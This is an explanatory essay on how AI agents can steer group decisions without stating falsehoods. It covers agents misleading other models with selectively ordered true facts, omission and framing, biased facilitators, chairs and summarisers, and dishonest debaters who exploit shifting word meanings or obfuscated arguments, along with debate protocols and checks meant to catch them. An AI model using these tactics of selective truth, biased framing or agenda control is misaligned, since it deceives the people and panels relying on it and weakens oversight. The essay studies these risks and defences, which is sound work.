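In experiments reported in *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), groups of cooperating agents misled other language models using only true fragments of information. The agents selected and ordered the fragments to make the models believe something false about events that had been the subject of real rumours. Success rates reached 74.4% for proprietary models and 70.6% for open-weight models, across 14 model families.

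Models specialised for reasoning were more susceptible than ordinary ones, although rewording a gamble hardly affects them. A gamble with stated payoffs is complete, whereas scattered fragments leave gaps for the model to fill. Hu and colleagues suggest that models misread the fragments because they try to fit unrelated facts into one coherent story. A model that reasons at greater length may be better at finding connections, including false ones.

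The misled models then passed on their conclusions, which deceived later judges more than 60% of the time. This may be the most worrying result for a panel, because the later judge hears from agents that are sincere, have no stake and seem to have reached the same conclusion independently. Checking their motives wouldn't reveal the manipulation, which happened earlier. The judge would have to work out what was missing from the evidence they had received.

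These success rates may overstate what one panel member could do. The agents worked as a team and presented their fragments as if they came from unrelated sources, whereas a panel member usually speaks under one name and can be questioned by the others. Leaving something out is also less effective when every agent has read the same file, although a misleading interpretation could still work. But panels often use several agents so that each can read different documents, and in that case the others may be unable to notice an omission.

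To measure how much one panel member can influence the verdict without lying, a developer could assign it a random side, tell it to argue honestly, and count how often the verdict matches that side. With two options and no influence, the verdict should match about half the time.

### Would models do this without being told to?

Hu and colleagues gave their agents a conclusion to promote. It is harder to say how often models mislead with true statements when nobody has asked them to, partly because researchers have rarely measured it.

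In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide misleading outputs into fabrication, omission and what they call pragmatic distortion, which is the use of true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implication. An agent that invents a test result for the transcription service is fabricating, and one that doesn't mention a failed test is omitting. An agent that says the service "passed every test we ran this month" when there was only one test is distorting.

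All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test for fabrication, but only nine test for omission. Three touch on pragmatic distortion, and none makes it the main subject. A model could therefore do very well on honesty benchmarks and still mislead people regularly. The gap is understandable, because to test for omission, benchmark designers have to specify what the model should have said, and to test for distortion, they have to judge what a reader would infer.

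Shi and colleagues also point out that a model can mislead without pursuing any goal. It might leave an important limitation out of a summary because its training rewarded confident, readable text. Such omissions should be less of a threat than deliberate ones if they favour different sides on different occasions, but a habit of leaving out caveats would consistently help the option with the most caveats.

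*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to the situation in a panel. It tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six kinds of task. The experiment varied the rewards, how useful manipulation would be, and the instructions, which ranged from a ban on manipulation to explicit permission. The paper's definition of manipulation includes withholding or arranging information so that people can't make an informed decision.

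In one task, five agents assessed four candidates. One agent had a private connection to a candidate, and the other four were neutral. Before any discussion, the connected agent rated the candidates privately. Zaman and colleagues measured bias as the gap between its rating of its favourite and its ratings of similar candidates. When the instructions permitted manipulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap averaged 19.7 points on a 20-point scale. Bias depended more on the quality of the candidates than on the instructions or the reward for winning.

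This is evidence that a private interest can distort a model's vote, but it doesn't show what the model told the others. Zaman and colleagues tried to measure which candidate each contribution to the discussion favoured. Their program agreed with hand checks 76.9% of the time, short of the 85% they had required in advance, so they dropped it.

The debate task doesn't answer the question either. Claude Opus 4.7 always argued the true side of a claim, and another model argued the false side, before three model jurors. The jurors' initial beliefs had four times as much effect on the result as the next most important factor, and it hardly mattered whether the instructions banned or permitted manipulation. But the researchers assigned the other model its false conclusion, so the task can't show whether that model would have chosen to mislead anyone. They measured the result by how far the jurors'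 beliefs moved, which doesn't show whether lies or selected truths moved them.

In a sales task, Zaman and colleagues classified each answer about a product as accurate, misleading or false. But their main measure combines misleading and false answers, so it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from true statements.

A model's behaviour in one of these tasks barely predicted its behaviour in another. Across five of the tasks, the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in sales. A developer who wants to know whether an agent will mislead a panel should therefore test it on a panel, with the kind of conflict of interest it is likely to have.

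### Is it enough to punish false statements?

In the ten-fact debate, the judge ends up at 50% instead of 94% even though nobody says anything false. A rule against false statements is attractive because it is fairly easy to enforce, but it would not have prevented this.

The rule has another weakness even when a speaker has only one thing to report. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) analyses a sender who wants a listener to believe that some quantity is high. The sender has private information about the quantity but must report it in a language that can't express it exactly. A résumé, for example, can truthfully list grades and degrees, but these are only a rough guide to ability. The sender incurs one penalty for departing from the literal truth and another for leaving the listener with a belief that differs from the sender's own. The listener knows what the sender wants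 and allows for predictable exaggeration.

The effects of the two penalties are easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the sender knows the quantity exactly, and the errors in the language vary as much as the quantity itself. Bertomeu and Cheynel's formulas then give these results:

| Weight of lying penalty | Weight of deception penalty | Average exaggeration (standard deviations) | Uncertainty that remains (share of original variance) |
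|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.13 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 28% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.13 | 44% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 5% |

If only lying is penalized, quadrupling the penalty removes most of the exaggeration but leaves the listener no better informed, because the listener was already subtracting the exaggeration. The remaining uncertainty comes from errors in the language, which a literally truthful sender passes on in full. If deception is also penalized, a heavier lying penalty leaves the listener worse informed, because it discourages the sender from correcting those errors. A heavier deception penalty leaves the listener with much less uncertainty, although the sender exaggerates more.

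A group still has reason to punish lies, because with no lying penalty the reports in this model become worthless. With a tiny penalty they are almost perfectly informative, but the exaggeration and the sender's total penalty grow without limit, and Bertomeu and Cheynel think the sender would probably refuse to speak. The most efficient way they find to get nearly full information with separate penalties is to punish deception heavily and tolerate some lying. They can reduce the sender's total penalty further by adding an extra penalty for statements that are both untrue and deceptive. On its own, that extra penalty would miss an agent that misleads people with literal truths.

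The model has one sender, a perfectly rational listener and a single number to report, so it doesn't directly cover a speaker who chooses which three of ten facts to share. It also assumes that an authority can measure and punish deception. Measuring deception is difficult with people, because it requires knowing what they would have believed if the speaker had been more forthcoming.

Selective reporting may be easier to detect in AI panels. A developer could give one set of fresh agents the full file and another set only the suspected agent's account of it, then compare their verdicts. In the ten-fact case, an agent that mentioned only the three facts against would leave its readers at 11%, compared with 94% for those who saw everything. A single gap would prove little, because any short account leaves something out. As with changes to a panel's question, repeated gaps favouring the same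 side would be better evidence, though still not proof.

Kovařík and Carey also mention holding a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but they warn that this could be harder to judge than the original question. To decide whether an omission was unfair, the judge needs to know what was relevant, and the debaters may disagree about that too. Comparing verdicts avoids that dispute, but only if the file is complete. If the suspected agent also compiled the file, both sets of readers would be missing the same facts.

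## How far can an AI chair, facilitator or summariser steer a group?

An agent that runs a discussion can influence most of the agenda without arguing for any option. Suppose one agent chairs a hospital panel choosing among three software suppliers. The chair decides when to open and close each topic, so it can move on from patient privacy before anyone mentions a supplier's data leak. It can call on the cost expert several times and never call on the security expert. If it divides the work, it determines which questions the panel investigates. If it drafts the recommendation, the others start from its choice of supplier and its reasons. If it writes the summary, the panel may never return to whatever it leaves out.

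In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) distinguish process interventions, such as keeping time or drawing out quiet members, from content interventions, in which a facilitator adds its own judgment or information. A rule that limited the chair to process would stop it from recommending a supplier. But the chair could still change the verdict by closing a topic early or skipping a speaker, since these are also process interventions.

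### What a coordinating agent controls

Software for building multi-agent systems often gives several of these powers to one agent. In the group chat in Microsoft's Agent Framework, an "orchestrator" determines who speaks and how the conversation flows. It can call on the agents in turn or use a language model to choose the next speaker. Microsoft's sample instructions tell the model to start with a researcher, have a writer produce the final answer, and finish only after both have "contributed meaningfully", which leaves the model to decide what counts as meaningful. Another pattern leaves even more to the coordinator. According to Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), the developer supplies a goal, a manager and some specialists, and the manager decides how they should work.

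According to an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the lead agent in Anthropic's research system breaks a query into subtasks and gives each of the other agents an objective, an output format and guidance on which sources to use.

In *TRINITY* (2025), the coordinator picks a model each turn and assigns it to plan, do the work or check the result. It also condenses the planner's output into the notes that guide later turns. The process ends when a checker accepts the answer or the turns run out, but the coordinator decides when to check the answer and which model does it. The coordinator can be less capable than the models it directs, so a weak model may decide which parts of a stronger model's plan the others see.

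A typical coordinator chooses the speakers, divides the task and controls what agents learn from one another, while a user or developer sets the original question. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* warns that such a coordinator becomes an information bottleneck. If an agent checking security finds a flaw that matters to an agent working on the system's design, the coordinator has to notice the connection and tell the second agent about the flaw. After several such handoffs, important details often disappear, even if the coordinator has no motive to hide them.

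### Facilitators that moved money

The clearest measurements of a facilitator's influence come from human groups. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed how to split money among three charities. Each member wrote down a split, talked with the others by text chat for up to five minutes, and then wrote down another. The donations were real and totalled $7,200, and groups that agreed more had more say in where the money went.

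One experiment, with 204 people, compared three models that had the same basic instructions. The other, with 675 people, used Gemini 2.5 Flash throughout and compared two kinds of facilitator with no facilitator. One facilitator mainly summarised, while the second followed a list of principles for spotting problems such as premature agreement, and often responded with questions. Every group tried all three conditions in random order.

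Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed closely without one. But both changed how much one charity, the Global Fund for Women, received:

| Condition | Words from the three members | Words from the facilitator | Change in the charity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 134 | 0 | (baseline) |
| Summarising | 128 | 186 | −3.8 points |
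| Principles | 132 | 120 | −5.5 points |

An equal split would give each charity about 33%, so the larger shift was about a sixth of an equal share. Nobody had told the facilitators to favour or oppose any charity. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators repeated unusual splits that members had proposed, which made those splits look like serious starting points. This is plausible but doesn't fit the figures perfectly, because the larger shift came from the facilitator that relied less on summaries.

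The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. With nine charities and two facilitators, they had 18 chances to find a difference, and about one would pass the usual 5% test by luck. Both shifts passed a much stricter 0.1% test, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The experiment can't show how far a facilitator could move a group on purpose.

A group's approval is poor evidence that its facilitator was neutral. Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard. But having one did not divide members' turns more evenly, and average ratings for feeling heard were 4.4 out of 5 with either facilitator and 4.5 without one. In the experiment that compared models, people preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini to Claude 4.5 Haiku. Those two models each wrote more than 500 words per discussion, roughly five times as much as the three members combined.

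### What a group would lose without a facilitator

Limiting the role too tightly could also make decisions worse. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates. For each candidate, each member saw four facts that the whole group had and two that nobody else had. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, and members had to combine their private facts to identify that candidate.

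The facilitator could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. Throughout the conversation, GPT-5 scored each move's usefulness from 0 to 100, and the facilitator acted only if the best score was above 70. The facilitator had no access to the candidates' ratings. Some groups shared one facilitator, while in others each member had a private one.

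Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose correctly. With either kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 did (56.5%). That is a large improvement, although with so few groups the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may have come from winning over the last dissenter in groups that already had a correct majority.

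A shared facilitator helped groups bring out information. These groups mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, which was not a significant improvement.

But getting people to share more doesn't always lead to a better decision. Alsobay and colleagues ran a similar task in which groups of five chose a city to host a sporting event. Their facilitator, GPT-4o, wrote to the group every 90 seconds, encouraged everyone to contribute and kept track of pros and cons. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without a facilitator. Every member added something new in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of those without a facilitator. But only 23% of the GPT-4o groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of the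 groups without a facilitator, a difference that could easily be chance. Human facilitators, who were other participants rather than professionals, made no significant difference to the decision either.

If the groups with an AI facilitator had added up the pros and cons they mentioned, 63% would have chosen the best city. Many had enough information to choose it but didn't weigh it that way. Their choices depended more on what they heard about the city that had looked best to every member at the start.

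Only Córdova's facilitator improved decisions, perhaps because it argued for alternatives, and because the participants knew exactly how to score the candidates and so had less room to weigh the facts in favour of an early favourite. The experiments also used different models and group sizes, so they can't show which difference mattered most.

Arguing for alternatives may be one of the most useful things a facilitator can do, but it is also easy to abuse. A biased facilitator could challenge the group only when it was about to choose an option the facilitator disliked. Banning such challenges would prevent this but might also remove much of the benefit. A developer could instead run many discussions and check whether the facilitator challenges some options more often than others when the group's reasons are equally weak.

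A facilitator with written rules is easier to check in this way. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a model write its own readable rules from transcripts of earlier discussions. Each time it decides whether to speak, it records which rules it used. In 462 new conversations, it took about 25% fewer turns than facilitators with instructions written for each task, and participants reported less friction and felt more comfortable speaking, though the two sets of conversations came from separate studies, so other differences may have contributed. Readable rules don't guarantee fairness, because a facilitator can apply a reasonable rule selectively. Liu and colleagues also developed the rules using participants' feedback and a model judge's preferences, and the charity experiments suggest that people may not notice when a facilitator steers them.

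### How facts disappear from a discussion

In a long discussion, agents often rely on a condensed version of what others have said. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information is lost when AI agents discuss a problem without people. The study used 710 moral dilemmas from an online forum and 1,044 news stories. GPT-5 broke each one into short facts that could be checked separately, and marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how a reader judged the case.

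Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. The agents then discussed the case for three rounds. After each round, a model judge checked which of the original facts still appeared in their messages. A fact was lost to the group if no agent mentioned it any more. When every agent could read all the others' messages, the groups lost this share of the critical facts by the end:

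| Model | Moral dilemmas | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 | 23% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 22% | 28% |

The worst loss of critical facts, about 72%, came when GPT-4.1 agents discussed news stories and each agent heard from only some of the others. Discussion itself seems to cause most of the loss with this model, because the agents lost only 19% when they answered three times without reading one another's messages.

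GPT-5 judged that the facts remaining in the agents' final messages, even when combined across all agents, would mislead a reader about the case in 65% of the dilemmas and 58% of the news stories. The agents tended to drop specific details more than general statements. However, an agent may stop mentioning a fact without forgetting it, and a good discussion should drop some details.

Wan and colleagues also tested dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After discussion, the agents got 19% of them wrong. Lost facts probably caused some of these errors, but perhaps not all, since the single model might also have made mistakes on a second attempt.

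None of these agents had to summarise for the rest, so the experiment doesn't measure a summariser's power directly, but it suggests that a dishonest summariser would be hard to spot. If honest agents routinely lose between a fifth and two-thirds of the critical facts, one more missing fact won't look suspicious, even if it would have changed the verdict. Losses also compound when one summary feeds into another. If each summary kept 80% of the facts in the one before, only about half would remain after three.

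Using different models helped somewhat. A mixed group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the critical facts in the news stories, while a group of three versions of GPT kept 36%. Telling agents to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but made little difference to how many facts they kept.

Wan and colleagues suggest keeping a shared ledger of evidence and recording caveats explicitly. A program could store the ledger and show it to every agent before the vote, so the summariser wouldn't control the only record they use. A person or model would still have to choose which facts to include. In the experiment, GPT-5 chose the critical facts, and human annotators agreed with its choices about 77% of the time.

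### When an AI drafts the group's position

A mediator that writes the group's statement has more influence over its content than one that only summarises the discussion. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with more than 5,700 people in the UK, usually in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

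Each member privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and never talks to the other members. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule that resists distortion by near-identical statements combines the predicted rankings and selects the statements that members see. The members rank these statements and criticise the winner. The machine then writes revised versions, and the members rank those.

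Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a chance of a bonus, so this doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after they used the machine, but didn't change when people only read and rated one another's opinions. Agreement shifted similarly when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the influence comes from the drafting role rather than from AI.

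The researchers also checked whether the machine's statements ignored minority opinions. On average, 29% of a group's members were in the minority, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Groups also didn't tend to move towards a side just because more of the statements leaned that way. These results are reassuring, but the researchers scored each statement by how much it agreed or disagreed with the proposal. A statement could balance the two sides fairly and still leave out the consideration that mattered most to someone.

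Participants had no say in choosing the question. A language model generated possible questions, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Participants also had little control over the list of statements, because the machine wrote them all and used predicted votes to discard drafts before anyone saw them.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. The only safeguard on the range of drafts was a check for exact duplicates. The predictions of how members would rank the drafts may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble explaining their views. They suggest letting members see and correct their predicted rankings. Pol.is, an online consultation tool, avoids part of the problem by having participants write the statements that others vote on. It maps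 where people disagree instead of producing a single consensus statement (*Habermolt*, 2026).

Members of a Habermas Machine group can criticise a draft, and their criticism affects the result. They preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. In a separate test, they also preferred revisions that used their criticisms to revisions written without them. But the machine wrote both statements in the final choice, so a member who disliked both could give them low ratings but couldn't stop one from winning.

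Tessler and colleagues (2026) describe the machine's statements as proposals that people should be free to reject. A group making a real decision would be freer to do so if the ballot included an option to adopt none of the statements. Without that option, the drafter has an advantage much like that of an agenda setter who makes every proposal.

Some critics object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with free deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply in part that a statement can record what the group still disagrees about and so provide an agenda for its next discussion. Such a statement would reflect disagreement more accurately, but it would also let the drafter influence what the group discusses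 next.

They also propose a way to use the machine with 1,000 people. It would write statements for 100 tables of ten, combine those into ten statements, and then combine the ten into one. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, which is better than seeing only the final one. But a specific objection from one table could be lost in any of the three rounds of condensing, and in Wan's experiment specific details were the most likely to disappear.

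## Do AI debate protocols stop a debater from steering the question?

When a chair closes a topic early or a drafter leaves out an objection, the other members may have no reason to look for the gap. AI debate gives an opponent a reason, because exposing the gap can win the debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. In this zero-sum game, two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides who wins, and may be told to pick whichever agent said the most useful true thing.

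The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is right, under optimal play, where each agent always makes the best move available, both do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

### A single line of argument

In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters don't list every relevant consideration, such as beaches and temperatures. Alice can't then switch to Hawaii, because giving up Alaska concedes that Bali is the better choice of the two.

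These rules already limit some kinds of agenda manipulation. A good option is unlikely to stay off the list, because a debater can win by naming it at the start. A debater also can't escape an objection by changing the subject, as agents in an ordinary panel sometimes do when their discussion drifts.

In a larger problem, the debaters have to choose which small part the judge will see. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are really 78,498. The judge can't count them all, so Alice has to say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check.

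Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both debaters play optimally, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. Alice chooses how to split the claim and Bob chooses which part to pursue, but neither power helps a liar. No matter how Alice splits a false total, at least one part is false, and Bob can pursue it.

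That only works if the words keep the same meaning from one round to the next, Bob can tell which part is false, and the judge answers the last question correctly. Later researchers found problems with all three assumptions.

### A word that changes its meaning

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe tests they ran at OpenAI in late 2019, with people as both debaters and judges. The questions were physics puzzles that confuse most people. One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other argued for a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

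Free-form debates fell well short of stopping a dishonest debater from steering the question, even with smart judges who spent about an hour on each debate. The debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or ask a new one to regain control of the conversation. Barnes and colleagues therefore added more structure. Each debater supported its answer with a few short claims, the other raised objections, and the next round dealt with only one disputed claim.

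Debaters then had less room to dodge questions, but they could still exploit vague words. In a practice example, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10. There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. To fill in the argument, suppose it says that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". Whether that works depends on whether "between" includes 5:

| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Are there two primes in it? | Can you add three and two? |
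|---|---|---|
| Includes 5 | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, because 5 counts twice |
| Excludes 5 | No, only 7 | Yes |

The argument fails under either meaning, but if the honest debater says there is only one prime between 5 and 10, the dishonest debater can say it meant to include 5. If the honest debater attacks the addition, the dishonest one can say it meant to exclude 5. Each reply sounds reasonable, and a judge who focuses on the final round sees only one of them.

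This trick is easy to spot with small numbers, but it caused trouble in the physics debates. In one puzzle, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The remaining ice does sink lower. But the tub overflows only if the ice and air together displace more water than before, and they don't. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean either the remaining ice or the ice and air together, depending on which suited the argument. Explaining this was hard to fit within the length limit.

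### Questioning an earlier copy

To stop a debater from changing what its words mean after an objection, Barnes and colleagues let the other debater cross-examine an earlier copy of it. The copy has only the information the debater had when it wrote the disputed words. In an example about prime numbers, the honest debater asks the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy was made before the objection, so it can't tell which meaning will be more useful later.

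If the copy says that 5 is excluded, the honest debater attacks the claim that there are two primes, and if it says that 5 is included, the addition. The honest debater can ask several times, say ten, and choose which answer to show the judge, so a copy that answers at random will eventually contradict what the dishonest debater says in the main debate.

A developer can easily make such a copy of a language model by saving the conversation up to the disputed message and continuing from there. Human debaters need a substitute, such as returning to the earlier round and replaying the debate once the meaning is settled. In theory, cross-examination also extends debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose intermediate steps are too long to describe to the judge in full.

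Barnes and colleagues thought that a sufficiently evasive debater might still get around the rule by calling the question badly framed and refusing to answer. The honest debater could then show the judge this refusal whenever its opponent tried to use the disputed claim.

A debater can still break the problem down in a misleading way when definitions are fixed. Barnes and colleagues found that the dishonest debater often broke the problem down wrongly, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that breakdown. The honest debater did worse when it spent the debate attacking this argument than when it presented its own. The rules therefore had both debaters build an argument at the same time and then object to each other's. That stops one debater from supplying the only breakdown, but the judge may still have to decide which of the two is right.

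### Flaws that neither debater can find

Even an honest debater who understands the subject well may not know which part of a false argument to attack. Barnes played both sides in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong, because its conclusion seemed to allow a perpetual motion machine, but couldn't find the mistake.

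Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but neither can work out its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of those statements is false, but the honest debater has to guess which. After a few rounds of splitting the ranges, the honest debater will almost certainly be disputing a true statement.

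The judge can't simply accept the objection that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about any long and correct argument. An obfuscated argument contains a false statement, so it isn't pure agenda manipulation. But the dishonest debater can hide that statement only by controlling how the argument is decomposed.

Debate protocols can avoid the problem by not splitting the question. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. The debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form a person could check. For a large piece of software, that could mean explaining how and why every part of the code works, which loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

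### Betting on the parts

Prover-estimator debate keeps the splitting but no longer requires anyone to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides the claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely they are to be true. A debate goes like this:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into smaller ones.
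3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims and for their combinations.
4. The rules compare Bob's first probability with what his new ones imply. If it was off in the direction Alice bet on, she wins an amount that depends on the size of the gap. If it was off in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats from step 2. In the last round, human judgment on the remaining claim settles the bet.

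Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average the more closely Bob's first probability agrees with her answer.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, of which exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can consistently say that the main claim is false, that exactly one part is false, and that each part has a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks a part and bets that 90% is too low, and a human checks the part. She wins 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob never found the false part.

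If all ten parts are true and Bob dishonestly gives the same figures, Alice wins 0.1 whichever part she picks. If the argument had 100 parts, Bob could deny the conclusion while giving each part a 99% chance of being true, and she would win only 0.01. The more parts an argument needs to be true, the less Bob has to misstate any one of them, and the harder it is to tell whether Alice was honest or just lucky.

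Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest Alice to have a stable argument. They measure stability with a number, ρ. If each part of the argument has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. An argument that needs all of its 100 parts has a ρ of 100. Suppose instead that a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is only 4. The possible rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob in a false estimate wins back more than she lost earlier.

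Alice seems to have a lot of power over the agenda, since she both splits the claim and chooses which part to pursue. But she does badly on average with a fragile decomposition, so training should push her towards one that can survive a few errors. The drawback is that a true answer also loses if every argument for it is fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such an answer from a false one with an obfuscated argument.

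The proof also needs Alice to split claims into only a few parts at a time. The bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2 to the power of three times the number of parts. This factor is 512 for three parts and more than a billion for ten. Bob must also have roughly the same knowledge and abilities as Alice. The 2025 version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which a July 2026 revision corrects.

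Discussing Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the formal work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of how serious the problem of obfuscated arguments is, because it doesn't solve the original examples. Many correct arguments, including most long chains of reasoning, fail if one step fails. Brown-Cohen and Irving say they haven't settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on the full protocol with long reading tasks. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but still describe their work as a study of misaligned incentives.

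### Picking the next part at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problems. Alice again splits the claim, but now she says which parts are true. If her answers don't support her conclusion, she loses at once. Bob then calculates how sensitive her argument is to errors, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, with more important parts more likely to be picked, and they continue with that part until a human judge checks the last claim.

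Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support her conclusion, and everyone has agreed that a majority is enough. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random would catch a lie about a quarter of the time. If she had claimed only 50 papers, she might be lying about just one, and the chance of catching it would be 2%. A reasonable limit on sensitivity would rule out the 50-paper argument.

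The chance of catching Alice shrinks with each level of splitting, because every pick has to land on a false part. With three levels and a one-in-four chance at each, a single debate has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching her. Running 200 debates would give about a 96% chance of catching her at least once, while checking every branch would mean examining nearly a million claims.

Li and colleagues improve on prover-estimator debate by making honesty a dominant strategy, meaning that each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. In the earlier protocol, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in a complicated way, which would probably make training harder. The new guarantee also covers each individual question, while the old one allowed Bob to lose on some questions as long as he did well on average.

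The protocol is also optimal for each question, up to a constant factor. If the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any protocol that treats the judge as a black box needs at least about ρ^d questions to find a flaw reliably. Li and colleagues conclude that a better protocol would need information about human judgment beyond the judge's answers.

The protocols give the debaters different amounts of control:

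| Protocol | Who splits the claim | Who picks the next part |
|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, prime example | Alice | Bob |
| Barnes and colleagues | Both debaters | The dishonest debater, to make the test harder |
| Prover-estimator debate | Alice | Alice |
| Li and colleagues | Alice | A weighted random draw |

The random draw takes away most of the debaters' control over which part comes next, and the limit on sensitivity restricts how Alice can split the claim. But the protocol also assumes that everyone has agreed on a rule for combining the parts, such as "a claim is true if most published papers support it". That rule is a criterion, so it is part of the agenda. If journals rarely publish negative results, Alice can describe every paper correctly and still win with a false conclusion. Li and colleagues require that a person can easily check whether a breakdown settles the question,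 and Alice loses if it doesn't, so protection against a misleading breakdown depends on a person noticing the problem.

The limit on sensitivity can also favour one answer over another. Suppose a software release is safe only if it passes all of 40 checks. Alice can show that it is unsafe by pointing to one failed check, an argument with sensitivity 1. To show that it is safe, she needs all 40 checks, so the sensitivity is 40. With a limit of 10, she would have to group the checks and argue for safety in two stages. Whoever sets the limit is therefore choosing to make safety harder to argue for, which may be sensible for a release.

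### Assigned and chosen answers

Most experiments on debate measure whether it helps a judge find the right answer, not whether a debater can steer the question. In studies from 2022 to 2024, short debates didn't help people answer reading comprehension questions. Longer debates did help when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but without such an advantage, debate often did no better than asking the judge directly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear gain in accuracy from training models to debate.

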